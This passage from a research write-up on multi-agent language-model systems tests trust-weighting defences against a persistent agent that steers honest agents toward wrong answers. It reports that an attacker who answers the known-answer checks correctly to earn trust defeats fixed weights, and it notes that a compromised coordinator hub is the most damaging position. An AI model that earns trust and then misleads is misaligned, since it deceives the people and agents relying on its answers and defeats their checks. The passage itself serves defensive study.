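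Abedini and colleagues suggest three defences, which are to add agents, make them more stubborn, or give suspect agents less weight. Extra agents cost money, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree even when nobody is misleading them, so the researchers concentrate on the weights. The system's owner asks each agent ten questions with known answers and sets the agent's weight to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets eight right has a weight of 0.64. The owner then shows the weights to the other agents.

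The table gives the share of honest agents that one persistent agent moved from a right answer to a wrong one. In the last two columns, that agent answers the ten questions correctly to gain trust. The spot checks update the weights on a random fifth of later questions.

| Model | No defence | Ten questions | Ten questions, attacker gains trust | The same, with spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
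| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed weights work well against an agent that is wrong from the start, but they are worse than no defence against one that earns trust first. Adding spot checks undoes most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The method is therefore risky where patient attackers are expected. Spot checks also need a steady supply of questions with known answers, and an agent that misleads others on only one topic could pass every check.

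In the model, trust weights can't help if the hub of a star is compromised. Each outer agent hears only from the hub, so the hub gets all the weight however low its score. The hub is also the most dangerous position to have compromised. Without trust weights, an attacker there succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 24% at an outer agent and 33% in a network where all the agents could talk to each other. A team with a single coordinator should protect the coordinator first, or give the other agents a way to check what it tells them.
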